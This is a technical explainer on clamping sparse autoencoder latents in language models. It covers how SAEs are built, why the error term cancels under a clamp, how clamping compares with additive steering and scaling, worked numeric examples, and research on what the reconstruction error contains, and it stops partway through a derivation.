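# Clamping sparse autoencoder features: reconstruction error, feature absorption and side effects

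## Sparse autoencoders, clamping and the two problems

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus a remainder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, mostly train SAEs on language models. The units of the dictionary are called latents, and many of them seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program. To clamp a latent is to hold it at a fixed value while the model runs. Clamping can test whether the model uses a concept to produce its output, by checking whether the output changes in the way the latent's name suggests. The test is valid only if the clamp changes the concept and leaves the other causes of the output alone, and there are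 two general reasons to doubt that it does.

### What an activation holds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn reads the list, computes something and adds the result to it. This running total is the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer, a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers. Later layers compute from this vector, so overwriting it during a run can change what the model writes.

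Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. SAEs are based on the explanation that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation vector moves in that direction. The network also has more of these directions than it has dimensions, which is possible only if the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. An Anthropic team demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but thought it unclear what carries over to real ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who applied SAEs to one of Anthropic's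 commercial models in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, still called the theory useful but not much tested.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe an example in which two concepts share a single dimension. Each concept is present on an input with probability $p$, independently of the other; $f_1 = 1$ when the first is present and $f_2 = 1$ when the second is. The network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout that takes positive $h$ to mean the first concept and negative $h$ to mean the second is right unless both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. The two then cancel to give $h = 0$, and the readout detects neither. If each concept appears on one input in a hundred, this error occurs on one in ten thousand, and the readout recovers about 99 per cent of each concept's variance ($R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$). A linear readout,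 which can scale and shift $h$ but not cut it off at zero, recovers at most half of that variance, however rare the concepts are.

The picture is similar with more dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions, and Shi and colleagues give the numbers for three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Any two of them have an inner product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only the first concept is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and discarding the negative values recovers the concept and its strength exactly. If all three concepts are present equally, the vectors sum to zero, so this state is indistinguishable from one with no concepts present. The overlap also affects editing. Adding $t$ along the first direction lowers the readings along the other two by $t/2$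 each, even if the edit was meant to change only the first.

### How an SAE is built

If activations really are sparse sums of many directions, one may hope to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE attempts this with two layers. The encoder computes one number for each of $F$ latents, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

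Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then adds up the decoder directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the activation of its latent, together with a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

This is the reconstruction. Whatever it misses is the error term:

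$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

It follows that $x = \hat{x} + e(x)$ on every token, however bad the SAE is.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss with two parts small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\right]$$

The first part is the squared length of the error term. The second penalizes activity, which drives most latents to zero on any given token. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a larger error. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ correspondingly long, which would shrink the penalty to almost nothing without changing the reconstruction. (Many SAEs instead fix the length of $d_i$ at one, so the factor drops out.) Templeton and colleagues used this loss, and they acknowledge that the penalty also lowers the activations of latents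 that should be on, so the reconstruction systematically understates them. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token, while JumpReLU SAEs, the type in the open Gemma Scope collection, learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. Up to 35 per cent of the variance may therefore have stayed in the error term. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

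The loss does not depend on what the language model does with $x$ afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because researchers can later check the latents against the downstream effects of the decoder directions, which training did not use. Clamping is one way to do this.

### The latent, its direction and its name

The literature often uses "feature" for three different things: a latent, its decoder direction and a concept. A latent is a unit in the SAE whose activation $f_i(x)$ varies from token to token. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is a vector in the model's activation space that stays the same for every input. The concept is something in the text or in the world that a researcher takes the latent to represent. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" because recovery is supposed to establish whether these units match the model's own.

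The encoder vector $w_i$ and its offset determine when a latent is active, while the decoder direction determines what a clamp adds to the activation. The formulas don't require the two vectors to match, so in principle a latent could respond to one thing and push the model towards another. Neither vector specifies the concept that the latent is said to represent. Researchers usually identify it by collecting the texts on which the latent is most active and looking for a description that fits them.

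A latent's label is a hypothesis, and Templeton and colleagues revised theirs for one latent as they found more inputs that activated it. The latent responded to a misspelt variable name in Python and to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English, so it did not detect typos in general. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid input in a function call, so the label "typos in code" was too narrow. They settled on a label covering a broad variety of errors in code, but added that they had not shown the latent to cover all such errors and suspected that many other latents represent other kinds.

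### Testing and controlling

The texts that activate a latent show what it responds to, but not whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond reliably to something and still have no function, so they used clamping to test their interpretations. When they clamped the code-error latent to a high value on a correct program, Sonnet produced an error message. Others clamp latents to control behaviour, for example to make a model more candid or less willing to help with a crime. In Anthropic's public demonstration Golden Gate Claude, clamping made the model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

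Control is the less demanding of these purposes. It only requires that the output change as the user wants and that the damage elsewhere be tolerable, even if the clamp works by disturbing other concepts. A test has to show that the clamped concept influences the output. For that, the clamp must change the concept, the output must change, and the clamp must affect nothing else that bears on the output, except through the concept. Without that last condition, the output could have changed even if the concept had no influence on it. Shi and colleagues build this requirement into their scale of claims about features, where a causal claim needs an intervention that moves behaviour "through the claimed pathway".

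*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* counts an action as a direct intervention on a variable if all its effects on other variables run through that one. A fat-handed intervention fails this condition because it changes the intended variable and also, by another route, other causes of the outcome. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a pill to find out whether a drug relieves headaches, and the patient feels better. The pill raised the level of the drug in the patient's blood, but being given a pill also raised the patient's expectation of relief, which can ease a headache by itself. The doctor can learn little about the drug from the improvement until she compares it with the effect of a sugar pill.

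*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) observes that in the standard formalism of causal diagrams, the effect of setting a variable to a value does not depend on how one sets it, whereas in practice it often does. This is relevant to SAEs because a latent is a number that the SAE computes from $x$, not a part of the language model that a researcher can set directly. Inside the model, the researcher can change only $x$, a vector that many other concepts share, and more than one change to $x$ can count as "setting the latent to 5".

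### The two problems

Clamping edits only the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, not the error term, which is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues added the error term back unchanged. Shi and colleagues review evidence that this term is partly predictable from the activation, which suggests that it is not just noise but contains structure the SAE failed to capture. Some of that structure may concern the concept under test, in which case clamping the latent to zero would remove only part of the concept. Clamping it to a high value could produce an inconsistent activation, for example one where the reconstruction represents a bridge but the error term comes from a text without one. The share of unexplained variance does not show how serious this problem is, because the SAE's loss weights a direction by how much it varies, not by how much it affects the model's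 behaviour.

Even when the error term is zero, a latent may represent more or less than the concept in its label. To test whether the concept is present when the latent is active, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of four latents. Strong activations fitted the labels well, but weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. They found it much harder to measure whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, and for the bridge they report only a basic check on the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages. A larger dictionary may replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), or a specific latent may take over a general concept on some inputs, so that the general latent stays at zero there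 (feature absorption). In either case, clamping one latent leaves unchanged the parts of the concept that other latents represent. A dictionary with too few latents tends to merge concepts that often occur together, and clamping a merged latent changes the second concept along with the first.

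## The arithmetic of a clamp

Latents are not part of the language model, so a clamp has to be applied as a change to the activation $x$. At every token, Templeton and colleagues replaced the chosen latent's activation with a fixed number, decoded the latents, added the error term back, and ran the later layers on the result. Most of this procedure cancels algebraically.

### Why the error term cancels

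Let $i$ be the latent and $c$ the value of the clamp. (The letter $c$ stood for the decoder's constant vector above; from here on it is the clamp value.) Putting $c$ in place of $f_i(x)$ changes one term of the decoder's sum, so the clamped reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The error term is $x - \hat{x}$, and adding it back gives

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

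The reconstruction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The clamp therefore shifts the original activation along one decoder direction, by an amount that depends on the input through $f_i(x)$.

The size of the error term therefore makes no difference to the edit. Suppose one SAE explains 65 per cent of the variance and another 99 per cent, but both contain latent $i$ with the same encoder vector, offset and decoder direction. Clamping it gives the same $x'$ in both. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a researcher could delete every other latent first and get the same result. This doesn't work with a TopK SAE, because whether latent $i$ is active depends on how large the others are. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, that a TopK SAE needs its whole encoder matrix to compute its latents. The error term still cancels, since the derivation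 doesn't depend on how the encoder computes $f_i(x)$.

If $d_i$ has length one, as in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the shift has length $|c - f_i(x)|$. Templeton and colleagues expressed clamp values as multiples of the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. They usually had to clamp a latent outside its normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related latents together, while a clamp changes only one. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, like one token repeated indefinitely.

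The clamp value can also be negative. The encoder never outputs a negative number, but the formula still gives a shift, in the direction opposite to $d_i$. Templeton and colleagues clamped their code-error latent to −5 times its maximum on a program with a bug, and Sonnet predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. On tokens where the latent was active, the shift was between five and six times the latent's maximum. Removing the latent's contribution accounted for at most one of those multiples, and the rest pushed the activation well past the point where the latent would be zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the direction influences how Sonnet treats bugs, but it is not an ablation.

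The edit consists of $d_i$ and a number, so its effect depends heavily on whether the model itself uses $d_i$. Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that it does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which every activation is a multiple $a$ of one unit vector $v$. Infinitely many TopK SAEs then have zero error, including pairs in which one SAE's active decoder directions are almost perpendicular to the other's.

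It is easy to construct such an SAE. Take a unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$, and let the dictionary contain $\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$. For positive $a$, activating both latents at $a/(2\cos\theta)$ gives exactly $av$, because the sideways parts cancel. Ablating the second latent leaves

$$\tfrac{a}{2}\, v + \tfrac{a}{2}\tan\theta\; u$$

At $\theta = 80$ degrees, the sideways part is about 2.8 times as long as the original activation and points in a direction not found in any earlier activation. Its length grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees. Reconstruction error could not reveal this problem because the error term was zero throughout.

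### Setting, adding and scaling

Papers use "steering" for several edits that differ in how the shift along $d_i$ depends on the latent's activation. Additive steering uses $x + a\, d_i$ with a fixed $a$, so it needs no encoder. With $a = c$, it matches clamping wherever the latent is inactive, because the clamp's shift is then $c - 0$. Templeton and colleagues ran many of their demonstrations on prompts that did not activate the clamped latent. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum on such a prompt, they were in effect adding a fixed vector.

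Scaling multiplies the latent's activation by a factor $\alpha$, which shifts $x$ by $(\alpha - 1) f_i(x)\, d_i$. A factor of zero ablates the latent, a factor of one changes nothing, and a factor above one amplifies it. An activation of zero stays zero under any factor, so scaling can strengthen a concept that the latent has already detected but cannot introduce one. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies scaling to models that control robots from images and instructions.

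Wu and colleagues also tried what they call minimum clamping, which raises the latent to $c$ if it is below $c$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that outputs, at each token, an amount to add to each latent. They describe the edit as simple addition, but their code adds these amounts to the latents, sets any negative result to zero, decodes, and adds the error term back. If the network outputs $v_i$ for latent $i$, the shift along $d_i$ is $\max(v_i, -f_i(x))$, so the edit applies any increase in full but can remove no more than the latent was contributing. Ferrao and colleagues note that this is not equivalent to simple addition.

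The table gives the shift along $d_i$ for a latent that is silent, weakly active or strongly active.

| Operation | Shift along $d_i$ | $f_i = 0$ | $f_i = 1.25$ | $f_i = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 5 | $5 - f_i$ | +5 | +3.75 | −3 |
| Raise to 5 only if below 5 | $\max(5 - f_i, 0)$ | +5 | +3.75 | 0 |
| Add 5 | $5$ | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Subtract 5, stopping at zero | $-\min(5, f_i)$ | 0 | −1.25 | −5 |
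| Double | $f_i$ | 0 | +1.25 | +8 |
| Ablate | $-f_i$ | 0 | −1.25 | −8 |

Only the clamp to 5 changes sign along its row. It amplifies the latent on a text where the activation would have been 0 and suppresses it on a text where the activation would have reached 8. This can happen whenever $c$ lies between zero and the latent's maximum. A clamp above the maximum always amplifies the latent, and a clamp at zero or below never does. Templeton and colleagues used clamps of 5 and 10 times the maximum, so the sign cannot flip on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues tested clamps from 0.4 to 100 times the maximum, and the sign can flip at 0.4 and 0.8.

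Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose additive steering for this reason. Duan measured how consistently each of several hundred latents affects the output across contexts, deliberately including both contexts where the latent is strongly active and contexts where it is weak or inactive. One score compares the direction of the effect in each context with the direction of the average effect. A clamp would lower activations above $c$ and raise those below it, so a latent would score as inconsistent even if its decoder direction had the same effect in every context.

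Clamping and additive steering also differ during generation. Within a fixed text, a clamp at one layer cannot change the latent's own activation at that layer, because that activation is computed from the layers below. But once the clamp changes the next token, the model processes that token from the first layer, so the latent's activation before clamping can change. Suppose that clamping to 5 makes the model write about a bridge, and that the latent's activation before clamping is now 4. The clamp then adds only 1, while additive steering would still add 5 and bring the total to 9. However, a clamp gives the latent the same value on every token, which removes any differences in its activation that later computation relied on.

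### A worked example

A dictionary of two latents in three dimensions is enough to show what happens to the rest of the activation. Let

$$x = (2,\ 1,\ 0.5), \qquad d_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

and let the encoder vectors be $w_1 = (1, -0.75, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.2, 1, 0)$, with no offsets and no constant vector. The encoder reads

$$f_1 = 2 - 0.75 = 1.25, \qquad f_2 = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4$$

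The reconstruction is $1.25\, d_1 + 1.4\, d_2 = (2.09,\ 1.12,\ 0)$, and the error term is $(-0.09,\ -0.12,\ 0.5)$. Both decoder directions are zero in the third coordinate, so the 0.5 must be in the error term.

Now clamp latent 1 to 5. With the error kept, the activation moves by $5 - 1.25 = 3.75$ along $d_1$:

$$x' = (5.75,\ 1,\ 0.5)$$

If we drop the error, the model receives the clamped reconstruction $5\, d_1 + 1.4\, d_2 = (5.84,\ 1.12,\ 0)$. All three coordinates have changed, although the clamp targeted only the first.

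Re-encoding $x'$ gives

$$f_1 = 5.75 - 0.75 = 5, \qquad f_2 = 1.15 + 1 = 2.15$$

Latent 1 reads 5, as intended, but latent 2 has risen from 1.4 to 2.15 without anyone clamping it. Its encoder vector has an inner product of 0.2 with $d_1$, and $3.75 \times 0.2 = 0.75$. In general, a latent $j$ that is active before and after the edit moves by

$$(c - f_i(x))\; w_j \cdot d_i$$

Duan uses a similar formula for latents at later layers, replacing $w_j$ with the later latent's sensitivity to the edited activation. That version is an approximation for small edits. The formula with $w_j$ is exact at the edited site for a ReLU encoder, as long as the latent stays active.

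It would be natural to conclude that the clamp added some of latent 2's concept to the activation, but in this example it didn't. The first two coordinates of $x$ are a sum of $d_1$ and $d_2$ in only one way, with 1.25 of each. The encoder's reading of 1.4 for latent 2 was therefore 0.15 too high. After the clamp, the correct amounts are 5 and still 1.25, and the reading of 2.15 is 0.9 too high. The shift along $d_1$ left the amount of $d_2$ alone and made the encoder's mistake six times as large. Whether the rise matters for behaviour depends on the model's later layers. If they pick up the second concept with a vector like $w_2$, they will respond as though it had increased. (A real dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so there is usually no single correct set of amounts to check the encoder against.)

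The mistake lies in the encoder vector $w_2$. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the decoder directions as the learned features because the encoder may respond to more than the signal of interest. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) starts training with each encoder vector equal to its decoder direction, so that each latent at first detects roughly the direction it writes. Keeping them equal would not help here. With $w_1 = d_1$ and $w_2 = d_2$, both latents would read 2, and the reconstruction would be $(3.2,\ 1.6,\ 0)$, which is far too long because each latent's reading would also include the part of the other that overlaps with it. An encoder has to subtract that overlap, which $w_1$ does exactly and $w_2$ only partly.

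### Recomputing the error term

If the edited activation has a new reconstruction, one might think that the original error term is out of date and that a careful researcher should compute a new one. The new reconstruction is $5\, d_1 + 2.15\, d_2 = (6.29,\ 1.72,\ 0)$, so the new error term is

$$(5.75,\ 1,\ 0.5) - (6.29,\ 1.72,\ 0) = (-0.54,\ -0.72,\ 0.5)$$

Its length is 1.03, about twice the original 0.52. But adding it to the new reconstruction gives

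$$(6.29,\ 1.72,\ 0) + (-0.54,\ -0.72,\ 0.5) = (5.75,\ 1,\ 0.5) = x'$$

The error term is defined as the activation minus its reconstruction, so the two always add up to the original activation. Recomputing both at a single site changes how the activation is split between them, but not the activation passed to the rest of the model.

Clamping again after re-encoding can change the result. For latent 1 a second clamp does nothing, because $w_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ and re-encoding therefore gives exactly 5. For latent 2, $w_2 \cdot d_2 = 0.92$. Clamping latent 2 to 5 in the original activation shifts the activation by 3.6 along $d_2$, and re-encoding then gives $1.4 + 3.6 \times 0.92 = 4.71$. A second clamp adds another 0.29 along $d_2$ and brings the re-encoded value to 4.98. Repeating this converges on a total shift of $3.6 / 0.92 = 3.91$. So "latent 2 set to 5" can mean a shift of 3.6, if 5 is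 the value given to the decoder, or 3.91, if 5 is the value the encoder outputs afterwards.

The result also depends on how the researcher holds other latents fixed. Suppose the researcher wants latent 1 at 5 and latent 2 at its old value of 1.4. Setting both at once in the original activation gives $x'$ again, because latent 2 is already at 1.4, and re-encoding still gives 2.15. The researcher could instead clamp latent 1, re-encode, and then set latent 2 back from 2.15 to 1.4. This subtracts $0.75\, d_2$ and gives $(5.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$. Latent 2 now reads 1.46, close to its old value, but the correction has reduced the amount of $d_2$ in the activation from 1.25 to 0.5, removing more than half of what the latent stands for.

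### Where the error term still matters

The cancellation applies to a clamp at one site with the error term kept. Dropping the error term subtracts it from $x'$ at every token, in addition to the clamp's own effect, so even a clamp that sets the latent to its existing value would change the activation from $x$ to $\hat{x}$. In the example, the error has length 0.52, which is small compared with the clamp's shift of 3.75. But a clamp from 1.25 to 1.5 shifts the activation by only 0.25, so most of the change would come from the missing error. Isolating the effect of a clamp without the error term requires comparing it with a run on the unclamped reconstruction $\hat{x}$. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* includes such a run to check the SAE's fidelity, and keeps the error term in its edits.

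Keeping the error term has a drawback if it holds part of the concept, because the clamp leaves that part unchanged. Suppose a later layer measures the first concept with the vector $r = (1, -0.75, 1)$, which differs from $w_1$ only in also using the third coordinate. The original activation gives $1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$. Ablating latent 1 changes the activation to $(0.75,\ 1,\ 0.5)$. The SAE's encoder now gives zero for latent 1, but the later layer still gets 0.5, which is 29 per cent of the original value. If the output did not change, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. Clamping upwards also leaves the third coordinate unchanged. If that coordinate normally rises in proportion to the latent, it should be 2 when the latent reaches 5, but it is still 0.5 in the clamped activation.

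A misreading of $f_i$ by the encoder carries over into the edit as well. If the activation contains an amount $g_i$ of the decoder direction and the encoder reads $f_i$, then after a clamp it contains

$$c + (g_i - f_i)$$

The difference $g_i - f_i$ remains in the error term. If the sparsity penalty has made the reading too low, ablation leaves some of the direction behind, and if the reading is zero, ablation removes nothing. If the reading is too high, ablation removes too much. Ablating latent 2 in the example subtracts 1.4 of $d_2$ from an activation that contains only 1.25, and the second coordinate, which no other latent can write to, goes from 1 to −0.12. Additive steering avoids this problem because it adds the same amount regardless of the encoder's reading.

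With clamps at several layers, the choice between an old and a new error term does affect the model's input, because a clamp at an early layer alters the activation that a later layer receives. If the researcher computes the later layer's error term from this altered activation, the derivation still holds, with the altered activation in place of $x$. The result is different if the researcher uses an error term saved from a run without any clamp. For example, assume the later layer receives $x' = (5.75,\ 1,\ 0.5)$ unchanged and uses the same SAE. The reconstruction is $(6.29,\ 1.72,\ 0)$, and adding the saved error gives $(6.20,\ 1.60,\ 0.5)$. This differs from $x'$ by $0.75\, d_2$, even with no clamp at the later layer, because the saved error term corrects for a misreading of 0.15 and the misreading is now 0.9. The saved error term also fixes the third coordinate at 0.5, so it would have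 undone any change the early clamp had made to that coordinate.

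## What the reconstruction error contains

A clamp that keeps the error term passes it unchanged to the later layers, including any part that represents the concept being tested. Researchers have measured the error term's size and its effect on the output, but they know much less about which concepts it contains.

### How much the SAE misses

Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the error term, and one might hope that a larger dictionary would pick up the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied this at OpenAI. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design, five sixths of the way through the network. Their measure of error is the mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation,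 so a value of 0.2 means that 20 per cent of the variance is unexplained. For $F$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, they fitted

$$L(F, k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln F - 0.042 \ln k \ln F} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't contain $F$, so it stays the same however wide the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that such a constant should exist, but including it improved the fit substantially. The coefficients imply these unexplained shares of the variance:

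| Active latents ($k$) | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Constant term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 128 active latents, doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 14 per cent. At 16 million latents the constant makes up three quarters of the error, so widening the dictionary further reduces the error only a little. Allowing more active latents lowers the constant, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that it also made the latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same $k$.

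The constant is better read as an extrapolation from the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained than as a limit on every possible dictionary. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which examines how the law varies between layers, describes it as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given number of active latents. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent by having a direction for each activation (it would also be useless, because its latents would have no structure). One explanation they offer for the constant is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a wider dictionary would capture so slowly that the remaining error looks constant.

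*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits a power law with no constant term to SAEs for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize whole documents. For fixed $k$, the error falls as $F^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.12 and 0.18. This doesn't show that embeddings can be reconstructed completely, because a constant term becomes visible only when the shrinking term is small enough. Gao and colleagues also fitted a law without a constant term at first.

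Explained variance is also hard to compare between models. The unexplained share is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so if the variance doubles and the error stays the same, that share halves, for example from 20 to 10 per cent. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports this pattern in the middle layers of models of increasing size, though not as a general law. At fixed sparsity, explained variance rose because the activations varied more, while the reconstruction preserved the model's behaviour less well. The arithmetic is a reason not to accept an SAE on explained variance alone.

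### What the missing part does to the output

A more direct measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. On another common scale, where the intact model scores 100 per cent and a model with that layer's activation set to zero scores 0, the same SAE scores 98.2 per cent. Zeroing the activation damages the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score, so Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute.

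Scores on that scale still help to compare SAEs for one model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives results for three SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model. The sparser SAEs had larger errors and recovered less of the loss. The SAE with about 82 latents active per token left 10 per cent of the variance unexplained and recovered 96 per cent of the loss. The figures were 16 and 90 per cent with about 33 active latents, and 25 and 84 per cent with about 9.

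These figures don't separate the size of the error from its direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared the reconstruction with a random change of the same size. For each activation $x$ in GPT-2 small, an early and fairly small language model, he substituted either $\hat{x}$ or $x + u$, where $u$ is a random vector with $\lVert u \rVert = \lVert e(x) \rVert$. The two replacements are equally far from $x$. He then compared the model's next-token probabilities $q$ with the original probabilities $p$, using the KL divergence:

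$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Over two million tokens, substituting the reconstruction produced an average divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random change did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

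Gurnee ruled out two simple causes. Reconstructions tend to be too short, but shortening $x$ to the length of $\hat{x}$ while keeping its direction left the output almost unchanged. The other possible cause was that errors at neighbouring tokens reinforce each other, whereas random vectors would not. When he made the change at only one token in each text, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence at that token as a random vector did. The gap varied a lot between tokens. Compared with 500 random changes at the same token, many individual reconstructions did about as much damage as the typical random change, and many did far more.

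He suggested several explanations. The SAE may fail to represent concepts that are present on nearly every token, because the sparsity penalty discourages features that are active that often. Position in the text is a possible example, since GPT-2 small uses about 20 dimensions for it. The model may also represent some things in a form other than directions, or the SAEs may have had too little training. But the random changes may also have been an unfair comparison. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the others have little effect on the model's output, about half of a random vector's squared length lies in dimensions that hardly matter. For small changes the KL divergence grows with the squared length, so this alone would make the reconstruction look twice as harmful as a random change. To produce a ratio of 4.5 in the same way, 78 per cent of the dimensions would need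 to have little effect.

A reader of Gurnee's post argued that the gap could be a good sign. Later layers may barely respond to small changes along each direction they use. A random vector makes small changes along many of these directions, while an error confined to a few of them makes large changes. An SAE that found the right directions but got their strengths wrong would then do more damage than noise. Gurnee thought the explanation had to be more complicated, because it implied that nearly every reconstruction would be unusually harmful, and many were not.

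Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether the comparison was fair. They replaced the uniformly random vector with the difference between two real activations from other texts, scaled to the length of the error. They also tried the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both baselines vary mostly along the same directions as real activations. They reproduced Gurnee's gap with uniformly random vectors, but most of it disappeared with the new baselines. The divergences were nearly the same at layer 6 but differed more at some other layers.

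Lee and Heimersheim's result means that the damage done by the reconstruction is ordinary for a change of that size in directions the model uses. This weakens the claim that SAEs make unusually bad errors, but the damage is the same under the old and new comparisons, so the result gives no reason to treat the error term as harmless noise. The length of the error is also an unreliable guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim discuss SAEs trained to minimize the change in the model's output, which can have a large error term with a small effect on the output.

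### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error term can be predicted from the activation by a linear map. They used open SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted the matrix $B$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \lVert B x - e(x) \rVert^2$$

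A linear map $B$, fitted on part of the data (with an added constant, omitted here) and tested on the rest, can predict some of an SAE's reconstruction error $e(x)$ from the activation $x$. The prediction $Bx$ is the linear error, and the remainder, $e(x) - Bx$, is the nonlinear error. Across SAEs, the linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error, typically about half. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with between 70 and 95 per cent of its variance explained.

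A missing direction would produce this result. In the worked example of the previous section, neither decoder direction has a third coordinate, so the error term always contains $(0, 0, x_3)$. This is a linear function of $x$, so the regression would recover it exactly. Engels and colleagues also tested another explanation, that $B$ only corrects for reconstructions that are too short. The open Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. If $Bx$ only made up this difference, its cosine similarity with $x$ would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

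The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance among SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. This held for individual tokens as well as on average, and larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. A nonlinear error that doesn't shrink would help explain Gao and colleagues' constant, but Engels and colleagues' extrapolation leaves some linear error too, even at very large widths.

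To interpret the split, they assume that an activation is a sparse sum of directions plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. Let $v_j$ be the model's own directions and $g_j$ their amounts. If the SAE has learned the directions in a set $S$, the error term is, apart from constants,

$$e(x) = \sum_{j \notin S} g_j v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in S} (g_j v_j - f_j d_j) \;+\; \mathrm{dense}(x)$$

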